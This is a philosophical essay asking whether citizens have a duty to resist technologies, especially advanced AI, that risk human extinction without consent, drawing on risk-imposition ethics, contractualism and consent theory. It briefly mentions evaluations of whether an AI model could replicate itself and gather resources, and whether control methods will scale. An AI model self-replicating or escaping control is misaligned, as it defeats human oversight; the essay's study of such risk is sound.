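# Is there a duty to resist technologies that endanger humanity without its consent?

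## The question and the argument for a duty to resist

Some technologies may endanger the lives of everyone on Earth. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual examples, and many writers add fossil fuels because of climate change. Most of the people in danger never agreed to the risk. A citizen who believes this faces the practical question of what she must do when others risk her life without her consent. Philosophers have mostly studied parts of that question separately, in work on the ethics of risk, collective action, and when citizens should obey the law.

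This situation arose before AI. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, worried before its July 1945 test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The mathematician Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that three of them examined the problem, found ignition very unlikely, and ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström sees the same pattern in 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 after concluding that it was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and that the risks needed more research. He compares the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, except that the driver asks his passengers first. Apart from opinion polls,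 nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk from AI.

A few people respond by breaking the law. In 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a protester whom prosecutors accused of helping to chain shut OpenAI's entrance, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). Others sign petitions or turn down jobs. Most people do nothing, and the hard question is whether they are failing in a duty.

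### Existential risk, risk imposition and resistance

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why a definition covering only extinction is too narrow. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, survivors might live at subsistence level and never rebuild advanced civilisation. She also points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. She then turns to broader definitions, which count any event about as bad as premature extinction and could include a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

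Broader definitions depend more on values that people do not share. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp (2021) object in *Democratising Risk* that this would count a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe. A duty meant to bind ordinary citizens can hardly rest on that definition. The narrow definition also avoids a dispute that Greaves describes, over whether it is bad that future people never come to exist, because extinction would kill people who are alive now. For this reason, Häggström has come to think arguments from distant generations "an impractical detour", though he has some sympathy with them.

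To impose a risk is to raise other people's chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still imposed a risk. According to a Jotwell review of an article by the philosopher John Oberdiek, if imposing a risk is wrong, it is wrong even when no injury results. That matters more for extinction than for drunk driving, because nobody would survive an extinction to object to it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes societal risks, such as those from a liquefied gas plant, which tend to fall on people involuntarily, from individual risks, such as those of a fatty diet, which people are freer to choose.

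Resistance here means any effort to stop or slow a technology, from petitioning, voting and refusing to work on it to breaking the law. This follows the broad usage of the philosopher Candice Delmas, whose book *A Duty to Resist* (2018) describes a continuum of dissent that includes both lawful and unlawful acts. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes a list that runs from petitions and demonstrations to strikes, slowdowns and boycotts. Someone could therefore fulfil a duty to resist entirely by writing to legislators. Civil disobedience is only a small part of this range. On the most widely accepted account, given in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Civil Disobedience", it is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies.

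But Delmas writes about injustice in laws, institutions and social norms, so anyone who applies her reasoning to a technology must first show that building it wrongs somebody.

### Four verdicts on resisting

Suppose a woman spends her weekends campaigning against the development of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks), while her brother, who shares her fears, stays home. People who approve of her may mean different things, which commit them to different views of him.

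They may mean only that she is permitted to campaign, in which case neither sibling does anything wrong. Or they may admire her without faulting him. Philosophers call such good but optional acts supererogatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern discussion to a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson, whose standard example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others.

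An imperfect duty requires more of the brother. He must promote an end, but he may choose when, how and how much. He need not join his sister's campaign, or any other particular campaign, but he fails in his duty if he never does anything to promote that end. Under a strict requirement, there is some definite thing that he must do, and he does wrong by not doing it.

An imperfect duty is as binding as any other duty and differs only in how much it leaves to personal choice. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers' attempts to define supererogation, or optional good deeds, as a kind of imperfect duty mostly fail. The two are easy to confuse because neither requires anyone to attend a particular march.

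People have confused heroism with duty in politics too. Delmas opens with the Freedom Riders, who in 1961 rode racially mixed buses through the segregated American South and met mobs with bats and iron pipes. Such courage can make resistance look like heroism, and so optional for ordinary people. But when a journalist asked one rider why he thought it was his responsibility, he said it was every American's. Delmas observes that even philosophers who defend civil disobedience generally treat it as permissible rather than required.

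There may be a reason for their caution. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that, in a theory of resistance that starts from the oppressed, the oppressed would have a right to resist before they had a duty to, since they usually suffer the harms of the struggle and should have a large say in when to begin it. Extinction complicates this, because almost everyone who might resist is also in danger.

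### Harming, preventing harm and refusing to take part

Building a dangerous machine is different from failing to stop one, but whether that difference matters morally is an old dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones intends to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thinks Jones is no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replies that the distinction concerns justification. He holds that the right not to be harmed by someone is stronger than the right to that person's help, so it takes weightier reasons to override it. Smith and Jones can still be equally wicked, since neither has any justification.

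Imposing a risk can count as doing harm rather than allowing it, even when the harm is not certain. The same entry describes a poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of failing to kill. If the victim dies, the poisoner has still killed her. This is also true when someone else would have done the same thing. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer who tortures a man to death, though a colleague would have done so if the officer had stayed at home. It seems plain that the officer killed the man. If she is right, a laboratory is not a bystander just because a rival would have built the same system a few months later.

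Citizens can resist by refusing to take part or by opposing what others do. Henry David Thoreau refused to pay his poll tax in protest at slavery and the war against Mexico, and justified this as withdrawing his cooperation from the government. Such refusal is the natural way to fulfil a duty not to harm. Opposition fulfils a duty to prevent harm, which can apply even to people who had no part in the matter. For example, the physicians who campaigned against nuclear war in the 1980s had built no warheads, yet their international association claimed that doctors have duties to prevent global catastrophe, as *Existential Health Care Ethics* (Kellis, 2025) reports.

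Refusal and opposition often overlap in practice. Thoreau withheld his taxes and urged his neighbours to do the same, and an engineer who organises a walkout does both. But a farmer who doesn't own shares in an AI company, work for one or have an account with one has nothing to refuse. If she has a duty to resist, it must be a duty to prevent harm.

### The five premises

With those distinctions in place, the argument for a duty to resist can run as follows.

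1. Some people impose a serious risk of extinction on everyone.
2. Imposing such a risk without justification wrongs the people exposed to it.
3. Neither consent nor a fair public decision supplies the justification.
4. When institutions fail to stop a grave wrong, people have a duty to resist it.
5. The duty reaches individuals, even though only many people acting together can succeed.

So individuals have a duty to resist.

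"Extinction" here includes a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The argument also depends on an unstated empirical claim, that institutions have failed, and whether this is true may change from year to year. A defender of AI might argue that the benefits justify the risk even without consent or a public decision, so premise 3 supports the conclusion only if that defence fails.

Rejecting different premises has different consequences. Premise 1 could fail because the risk is negligible, in which case there is nothing to resist. It could also fail because nobody imposes the risk. For example, people might have a duty to help deflect an approaching asteroid, but there would be no wrongdoer to oppose.

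If premise 2 is false, exposing people to danger does not by itself wrong them. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) notes that many philosophers accept a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm, and that attempts to spell it out run into notorious puzzles. Without such a right, citizens could still oppose a dangerous technology as they oppose any foolish policy, but those at risk would have no complaint of their own against its makers.

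Premise 3 involves two kinds of agreement. Individual consent is informed, voluntary agreement by each person exposed to the risk. Collective authorisation is approval of the risk by a fair public procedure that binds even those who voted against it. If either had been obtained and was sufficient, opponents could still argue against the technology, but they could no longer say that its builders were wronging them.

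Even then, there might still be a weaker case for acting. One of the four grounds Delmas uses is the Samaritan duty to rescue people from grave danger when the burden on the rescuer is reasonable. A rescuer does not need to find a culprit first. Someone who rejects premise 2 or 3 could therefore still hold that people should help prevent extinction, though if a fair vote had approved the risk, it would be harder to say what form that help may take.

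If premise 4 fails, the makers of the technology would still be wronging everyone, and resisting them would be permitted, perhaps admirable, but the brother who stays at home would be blameless. This is close to the view Delmas finds in most of the philosophical literature. If only premise 5 fails, there is a duty to resist, but it belongs to governments or to humanity as a whole, and no single person does wrong by ignoring it.

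Even if all five hold, the conclusion does not settle whether the duty is imperfect or strict, and it does not justify any particular method of resistance. Someone who accepts it might be obliged to do no more than write an occasional letter.

### How the four technologies differ

The argument speaks of "some people" and "everyone" as if the two groups were always easy to tell apart. They are not.

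| Technology | Who imposes the risk | Who gains | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The nine governments that keep arsenals | Those states and their allies, if deterrence works | The same governments, alone or by treaty |
| Climate change | Nearly everyone who burns fossil fuels, the rich far more than the poor | Energy users and fuel producers | No single actor; the large economies together |
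| Pathogen research | Laboratories that create or alter dangerous strains, and their funders | The researchers, and the wider public if the work yields vaccines or early warning | Funders, host institutions and national regulators |
| Advanced AI | A small number of companies and their backers | Owners, staff and users, and perhaps many others | The companies themselves, or governments acting together |

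Some nuclear arsenals belong to elected governments, which can claim to act for their own voters but not for the foreigners a nuclear war would also kill. Premise 3 therefore seems to apply differently to people inside and outside a nuclear-armed democracy. Taxpayers in such a country also help pay for the weapons, so they could resist by refusing to pay.

Climate change fits the argument least well. The people who impose the risk overlap with those who bear it, though those who emit least often have the least protection. Climate change is also less clearly an extinction threat. Greaves's climate example is a permanent fall in the number of people the Earth can support, without humanity going extinct any sooner. And because emissions come from billions of sources, climate change raises the strongest doubt about whether one person's action matters, which is an objection to premise 5.

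In pathogen research, a single team may carry out the dangerous experiment, and a funder or regulator can halt it without worldwide agreement, at least until another laboratory takes it up. Few citizens take part in the work or even know about it. The researchers often say they aim to prevent disease, so the dispute is largely about whether the benefit justifies the danger.

As with pathogen research, a small number of people make the decisions about advanced AI, but the gains are far more commercial. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, in May 2026 Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, other investors and employees held 47%, and the company was preparing to go public. Private firms cannot claim an electoral mandate, even in their own countries. They can stop developing the technology, but each has reason to fear that a competitor would continue, and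 a government that restrains its own companies has the same worry about companies abroad.

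## When putting other people at risk wrongs them

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping woman's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Premise 2 relies on the idea that he has still wronged her, and almost everyone agrees that he has. It is much harder to explain why without implying that everyone who drives a car also wrongs the people they put at risk.

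### Risks that never turn into harm

Philosophers call this a pure risk imposition, because no harm follows and the victim feels no fear. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed such cases in "Imposing Risks", a chapter of a 1986 book, and observed that someone might repeatedly endanger others without ever causing a bad outcome. In *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, Martin Smith argues that the man with the revolver infringes one of the woman's rights, as well as behaving badly. The signs he cites are that no amount of enjoyment could justify the game, that the woman or a bystander could use force to stop the man, and that the state could punish him although he hurt nobody.

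Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, recounts a contrasting case from Thomson, in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson claims both that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. If she is right, a terrible outcome does not prove that somebody took an impermissible risk, and the sleeping woman's survival does not show that the man with the revolver acted permissibly.

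But it is not obvious what the sleeping woman has lost. In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) answers that imposing a risk can reduce a person's autonomy by taking away options. He compares it with laying traps where someone might walk. She may never step on one, but she has fewer safe paths than before. The reviewer in Jotwell objects that talk of risk "limiting" options is metaphorical, and the sleeping woman does seem to wake with all the options she had the night before. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who never leaves the city. A risk of extinction is different because it is the same everywhere, so nobody can avoid it by going somewhere else. On Oberdiek's view that might be the worst case, though a sceptic could reply that such a risk gives nobody a reason to change her plans.

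Other philosophers deny that a risk is itself a harm. Stephen Perry, whose argument Steigleder (2012) sets out in *Risk and Rights*, points out that people talk about risk because they don't know enough. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work will develop a severe lung disease. If the world is deterministic, some of the men have the characteristics that let the toxin make them ill and the others do not, so each man's outcome is already settled. The figure of 25% then describes the group rather than a risk each man has, and it adds nothing to what happens to any one of them. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, also denies that risks are harms, whether risk depends on someone's beliefs or evidence or is an objective feature of the world.

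Trinity, the atomic test of July 1945, is a good case for trying out Perry's argument. The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied whether the bomb's heat could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy for the reaction to spread. They calculated that the hot air would radiate energy away faster than the reaction could supply it. They had only theory to go on because nobody had yet exploded a nuclear bomb, and because the project was secret, only insiders judged the risk. Their report is dated 1946, after the test. Even then, as Häggström notes, they warned that the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

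Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so on Perry's account nobody in 1945 was any closer to death from it. But it would be odd to conclude that the decision to go ahead needed no justification. If the people in charge had believed there was a one-in-ten chance of ending the world and had gone ahead anyway, a later proof that the danger was never real would not excuse them. They would still have been wrong to gamble with everyone's lives given what they knew.

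Perry can accept this. According to Steigleder, Perry thinks people have an interest in not suffering harm and, because that interest is so important, a further interest in its being secure, which rights can also protect. Premise 2 therefore requires only that people have some claim against others who endanger their lives, not that a risk be a harm.

### The paralysis problem

Even if the sleeping woman has a right not to have a revolver fired at her head, it is hard to extend that to a right not to be put at risk at all, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Smith's example is a man who makes toast, which might, with a chance of perhaps one in billions, start a fire that kills his neighbour. If everyone had a right against all risk, nobody could make toast or drive without permission. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*,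 calls this the Paralysis Problem.

The problem is especially serious for the American libertarian Robert Nozick. According to an account from Stockholm University, Nozick treats rights as absolute and holds that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself. He considered banning all risky actions, or permitting them if people pay compensation for any rights they violate, but neither solution is entirely satisfactory.

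Thomson thought that rights theorists would need a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. This would allow making toast and forbid Russian roulette. Smith shows how easily someone could get around such a rule. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man with the revolver first picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one chamber. The woman's chance of dying is then one in 600,000. This is below the threshold, so under the rule he infringes no right, but she could still justifiably complain, and a bystander could still justifiably knock the gun out of his hand.

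A threshold also gives people an incentive to spread a risk across more people. In an example that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. He shares the pond with one neighbour, who would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he uses the river, each of a million people downstream would face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between the two figures, dumping the chemical in the pond violates the neighbour's right, but dumping it in the river violates nobody's. Yet if the risks downstream are independent, using the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person. This is a serious defect when the risk is extinction, because a company could impose a one-in-a-million risk on all of humanity without violating anyone's rights.

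Smith's own solution is to measure risk by how much explanation a bad outcome would need. If the neighbour dies because of the toast, the death needs a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If the woman dies in the game of Russian roulette, it doesn't, however many revolvers the man chose from, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Smith proposes a right against outcomes that would be normal in the sense of needing no special explanation. His proposal handles both cases well, but its implications for a new technology are less clear. If the atmosphere had ignited in 1945, somebody would have had to explain where the calculations went wrong, so the ignition might count as abnormal and the test as low-risk, even if the physicists had put the chance of such an error at 5%. Smith allows that a person could also have a right against probable harms. Adding that right would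 help here, but it brings back the question of where to set the threshold.

McCarthy keeps the right against all risk and gives up the idea that rights are absolute. Someone who will die without a drug may take it from another person's supply, because her reason is strong enough to justify infringing the owner's right. In the same way, people could constantly infringe each other's rights by putting each other at risk, and mostly do nothing wrong. Critics reply that this trivialises rights, because a reason to infringe someone's right ought to be weighty, and preferring toast to bread is not a weighty reason. McCarthy tries to distinguish making toast from playing Russian roulette by intention, since the man with the revolver means to endanger the woman. But Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour because someone has offered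 him toast for it. This man intends only to get the toast, yet he is hardly better than the original gunman.

McCarthy would also require compensation. In *Morality and Risk*, his 1995 dissertation, he argues that many risk impositions are permissible but create a duty to compensate, and that an important way to do so is to promise payment if harm follows. Such a promise makes sense for cars, where insurers pay for injuries, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A company could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that $10 is a fair price for a one-in-a-million chance of death. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 billion, which the largest companies could perhaps afford. At the same rate, a 2% risk would cost $200,000 a person, or $1.6 quadrillion, many times what the world produces in a year. Payment in advance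 would also not be much like an agreement if nobody could refuse it.

Holm finds serious practical problems with both thresholds and compensation, and thinks the paralysis problem looks fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a solution that doesn't require a numerical threshold. As Knutsson (2025) reports in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Hansson thinks that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. He thinks a fair social practice of taking risks overrides this right if the practice works to the advantage of the person at risk. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each gains from being able to drive, and people who do not drive gain from ambulances and deliveries.

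Equal exposure alone would not be enough. Smith mentions Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which villagers draw lots and stone the loser to death. They all run a similar risk, but nobody gains anything worth it. Hansson's condition that the practice must benefit each person rules this out. A more difficult objection is that his account depends mostly on what "fair" means. A poor family beside a motorway breathes the fumes but makes few of the journeys, and people will disagree about whether the arrangement benefits that family.

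Still, Hansson's test is easier to apply to some technologies than to driving. An AI company's staff endanger a farmer with no connection to the company, but she doesn't endanger them. She might benefit from new medicines, but the company's owners decide how much risk to take and collect most of the profit. Knutsson lists this combination among the things that make a risk worse, along with the severity of the harm and the lack of consent. He also says that the kind of benefit matters. It may be right to drive a little dangerously to get an injured stranger to hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. By that standard, an AI company has a better case for imposing risk if it is trying to cure diseases than if it is making entertainment.

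Steigleder similarly thinks that people have a right not to face serious risks from others without sufficient reason, but also a limited right to endanger others, since otherwise they could hardly act at all. Premise 2 includes the words "without justification", so it requires only this kind of right.

### Judging people's prospects or their losses

Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, is one way to decide when a reason is sufficient. On this theory, an action is right if it can be justified to each person separately. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A utilitarian adds up the headaches and will let Ann die if there are enough of them. A contractualist compares Ann's complaint with each other person's complaint individually, and so saves Ann however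 many headaches there are.

This is straightforward when everyone knows what will happen, but when outcomes are uncertain, contractualists must choose between comparing people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) and comparing the losses that result (ex post). Johann Frick illustrates the difference in "Contractualism and Social Risk" with an example that Rüger retells. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another independently gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

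About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the riskier vaccine. A contractualist who compares the losses people eventually suffer will reject it, because at least one child is practically certain to die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. Frick thinks this is a mistake. Suppose Ann is the only patient, full health is worth 10 to her, and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. The riskier vaccine gives her an expected 9.99, so a doctor who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. Afterwards the doctor could tell the parents of any child who died that she had done what was best for that child when she had to choose.

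Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of which are reinforced. Someone else must decide which boxes the villain shoots at. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the hostage inside dies. If he shoots at the reinforced boxes, they stop the bullets but shatter, leaving 25 people disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will save her. But if the boxes are opaque, any hostage might be in the ordinary one. Each hostage then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view the decision-maker should let someone die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should change what the decision-maker ought to do.

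In *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (2026), Ossenkopp imagines a vaccine that will kill exactly ten people because they have a certain gene, though nobody knows who they are. Without the vaccine, everyone loses a finger. If the population is large enough, the vaccine improves each person's prospects, but Ossenkopp argues that appealing to those prospects conceals a conflict of interest between the ten people with the gene and everyone else. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

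Extinction is an unusual case for this debate because everyone dies if the worst happens, so there is no hidden group of victims. That removes the conflict Ossenkopp describes, so in one respect it should be easier to justify a risk of extinction to each person than a vaccine that will certainly kill ten of them. But people's prospects still differ. A man dying of cancer may reasonably want to speed up the development of an AI that could cure him, while a healthy child has much more to lose. A contractualist would have to justify the risk to the child as well.

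### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose that releasing a new AI system carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, but this is an average over a great many imaginary repetitions, in nearly all of which nobody dies. A product that gave each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of death would have the same expected number of deaths, but it would almost certainly kill about 8,000 people.

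| | Independent risks | One shared risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | One in a million | One in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Practically 100% | One in a million |
| What will probably happen | About 8,000 people die | Nobody dies |
| What happens if things go badly | A few hundred more people die | Everyone dies |

A utilitarian who counts only these deaths considers the two products equally bad and needs a very large benefit to justify either. Häggström calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A contractualist who looks at prospects also treats the two products alike, but she may readily approve both. Each person's complaint is only a millionth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and she won't add the complaints together. People often accept risks that small for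 a minor convenience. So whether the products seem acceptable can depend on whether someone adds up the risks to different people.

The contractualist who looks at losses will reject the product with independent risks, which is practically certain to kill someone, unless it prevents something comparably bad. The shared risk is harder for her, because the losses will almost certainly never happen. If she counts them in full, she faces paralysis again, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of leading to a global disaster. If she discounts them because they are improbable, she objects less to risking everyone's life at once than to 8,000 scattered deaths.

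That seems wrong, perhaps partly because the table leaves things out. When 8,000 people die, their families survive to mourn them, and a court can order compensation. After an extinction, nobody would be left to do either. Each victim would also lose her children, her friends and everything she hoped would outlast her. These are losses to individuals, so a contractualist can count them, and they make each person's complaint against extinction stronger than a complaint against an ordinary death. But the complaint would have to be enormously stronger to make up for odds of one in a million.

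Some philosophers conclude that both versions of contractualism need changing. Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that preventing a small risk of serious harm to a great many people should sometimes come first, contrary to the most popular versions of both. On his view, many serious harms can add up, but trivial harms can never outweigh a grave one. If Francis is right, someone can save Ann from her illness rather than cure a million headaches, and still worry about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

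But adding up also has problems when the chances are tiny and the stakes are vast. The standard comparison is with Pascal's wager that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. Häggström notes that if we count the ten thousand trillion people who Bostrom thinks might one day live on Earth, the one-in-a-million risk comes to ten billion expected deaths, more than the present population of the world. On Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for people settling other galaxies, even a chance of one in a million trillion trillion can come to trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out even everyday acts such as crossing a street. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that such appeals to the far future also conflict with plausible doubts about adding up people's claims.

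Häggström therefore thinks the figure of 8,000 deserves very serious weight, but he does not claim that it settles the matter. His caution is reasonable. If the risk of extinction is one in a million, whether a company wrongs people by taking that risk depends on disputes that philosophers have not resolved, so premise 2 would be a weak basis for telling anyone to resist.

### The taxi driver and the Faust parameter

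Larger risks are easier to judge. In Häggström's taxi example, jumping the drawbridge would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's close relatives. The passenger refuses without needing a theory of aggregation.

Häggström wrote this shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Unlike the driver, Altman had no reliable estimate of the risk, had far larger benefits and far more lives at stake, and did not ask the people in danger. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The fact that everyone survived GPT-5 does not refute his argument, because putting people at risk can wrong them even if no one is harmed, as in the case of the man with the revolver.

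However, the difference in scale may not help Häggström as much as he thinks. AI puts two billion times as many people at risk as the taxi does, but two billion times as many might also benefit. Each of them has her own possible gains and losses to weigh. A 1% chance of death takes about five months of life, on average, from someone who expects to live another 40 years. Nobody would give up five months to save five minutes, but many people might do so for a cure for cancer or dementia. A defender of AI could therefore accept the verdict on the taxi and still argue that AI is a better bet.

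The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made an argument of this sort. Häggström reports that in 2023 Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson defends accepting this risk by arguing that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that AI might save it from them.

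If so, AI is less like jumping the bridge than like the riskier vaccine, which was worth taking because the virus would otherwise have killed every child. Suppose that humanity has a 5% chance of destroying itself in some other way, and that AI would remove that danger while adding a 2% danger of its own. Then AI improves each person's chance of survival. But the argument depends on the alternatives. If a slower and more careful approach would bring most of the protection at a risk of 0.5%, then insisting on 2% exposes everyone to an additional 1.5% risk for the sake of speed. Häggström puts the current danger in double digits, an estimate that is far from universally accepted, and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

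He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from every other company. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of extinction is about 18% after 10 releases and 50.7% after 35.

The risks may not be independent. If they all depend on one unknown, such as whether current methods of controlling AI will work on much more capable systems, then surviving the early releases would be some evidence that later ones are safe, and the total risk would be lower. In any case, Aaronson's 2% limit was for AI development as a whole. To keep 35 equally risky and independent releases within that limit, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%, and no company knows how many releases its competitors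 will make.

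## What public consent to a shared danger would require

Aaronson's 2% is a limit he set for himself. A dying neighbour might accept a 10% risk, and the family across the road might accept none. But a technology that could end humanity puts them all in the same danger, whichever figure its makers prefer. According to premise 3, the makers have neither the consent nor the public decision that would entitle them to choose for everyone else. To test that premise, we need to know what would entitle them to do so.

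### One patient's veto

Medicine has some of the strictest rules on consent to risk. A patient gives informed consent when she is competent to decide, her doctors have told her what she needs to know, she understands it, and she agrees voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that if she refuses a substantial intervention, the doctors generally may not go ahead, even if they all recommend it and other people would benefit. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even at the risk of dying.

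Requiring each person's consent cannot work for a danger that everyone shares. If only one person in a million objected to a new technology, there would be 8,000 objectors among eight billion people, and any one of them could stop it. Häggström describes the resulting dilemma by drawing on Hansson, the philosopher who proposed a right against risk that a fair and beneficial practice can override. Giving everyone a veto would prevent large projects, including the kind that made the world rich, but without a veto some people will bear consequences they never agreed to. Hansson would not call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

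Hansson has two further objections to borrowing the idea of consent from medicine. Engineers often cannot say exactly whom a project will affect. And a request for consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have helped develop the alternatives. The first objection does not apply to extinction, which would affect everyone, but the second becomes stronger. People who could only say yes or no to superintelligence could not ask for a slower approach, or for AI limited to medical research.

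Requiring everyone's consent also leads to the paralysis problem, so premise 3 depends on whether something easier to obtain could be an adequate substitute.

### Consent without asking

*Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong, 2015) discusses how well explicit, implied and hypothetical consent apply to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate on a large scale. Of the three, only explicit consent requires asking people. Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to superhuman AI, because it could affect almost everyone on the planet.

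John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. Someone might similarly argue that people who have heard the warnings about AI and still use chatbots have accepted the risk. This argument has some merit. Someone who flies every week can't be very frightened of planes, and what people do is often better evidence of what they will tolerate than what they say.

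David Hume replied to this sort of argument by imagining a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Conduct counts as consent only if people can withhold it without unreasonable hardship. A woman who deletes her ChatGPT account loses a useful tool and still faces the same risk of extinction. Many people have no account to delete. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of American adults, 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all. *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (Green, 2023) makes a similar point about self-driving cars, noting that buyers sign consent forms but nobody asks pedestrians for their consent.

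Hypothetical consent is better established in medicine. A surgeon operates on an unconscious crash victim because the victim would surely agree if she could. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Kant connected respect for persons with what they could possibly or rationally consent to, rather than what they have actually agreed to. Hypothetical consent could justify some very large risks. If an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth and a nuclear explosion might deflect it, a government could reasonably try this without first asking eight billion people.

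But the surgeon may presume consent only because the victim can't answer. If she wakes up and refuses, he has to stop, even if he thinks she is being foolish. Most of the adults whom AI might kill could answer now, and they probably wouldn't all give the same answer. The dying man and the healthy child in the previous section have different things to gain and lose, so they could disagree without either being irrational. Hypothetical consent works best where nearly everyone has the same interests, as with the asteroid, and people dispute whether that is true of AI.

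### Votes and regulators

When one decision must apply to everybody, a vote at least gives each person an equal say. Green thinks asking a whole country to sign consent forms would be hopelessly impractical, and looks to elected representatives to protect the public instead. Unlike people who are ignored, those who lose a vote had a chance to persuade the others and can try again.

The standard objection to majority consent is that majorities can sacrifice minorities. A vote does not entitle a town to store its toxic waste beside its one poor neighbourhood. This objection applies less to a risk of extinction than to most other risks, because everyone who votes to accept the risk also bears it. They do not bear it equally, though, because an 80-year-old has far fewer years to lose than her grandchildren.

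An election also doesn't authorise every risk that the government later permits. Häggström thinks legitimate consent to AI would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. He adds that consent would matter even if AI turned out to be safe, because the companies' plans would still disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. His standard is stricter than the one for monetary policy, which governments set legitimately even though few voters understand it. But a government can reverse a bad decision about interest rates, and a stricter standard seems fair when a mistake would be permanent.

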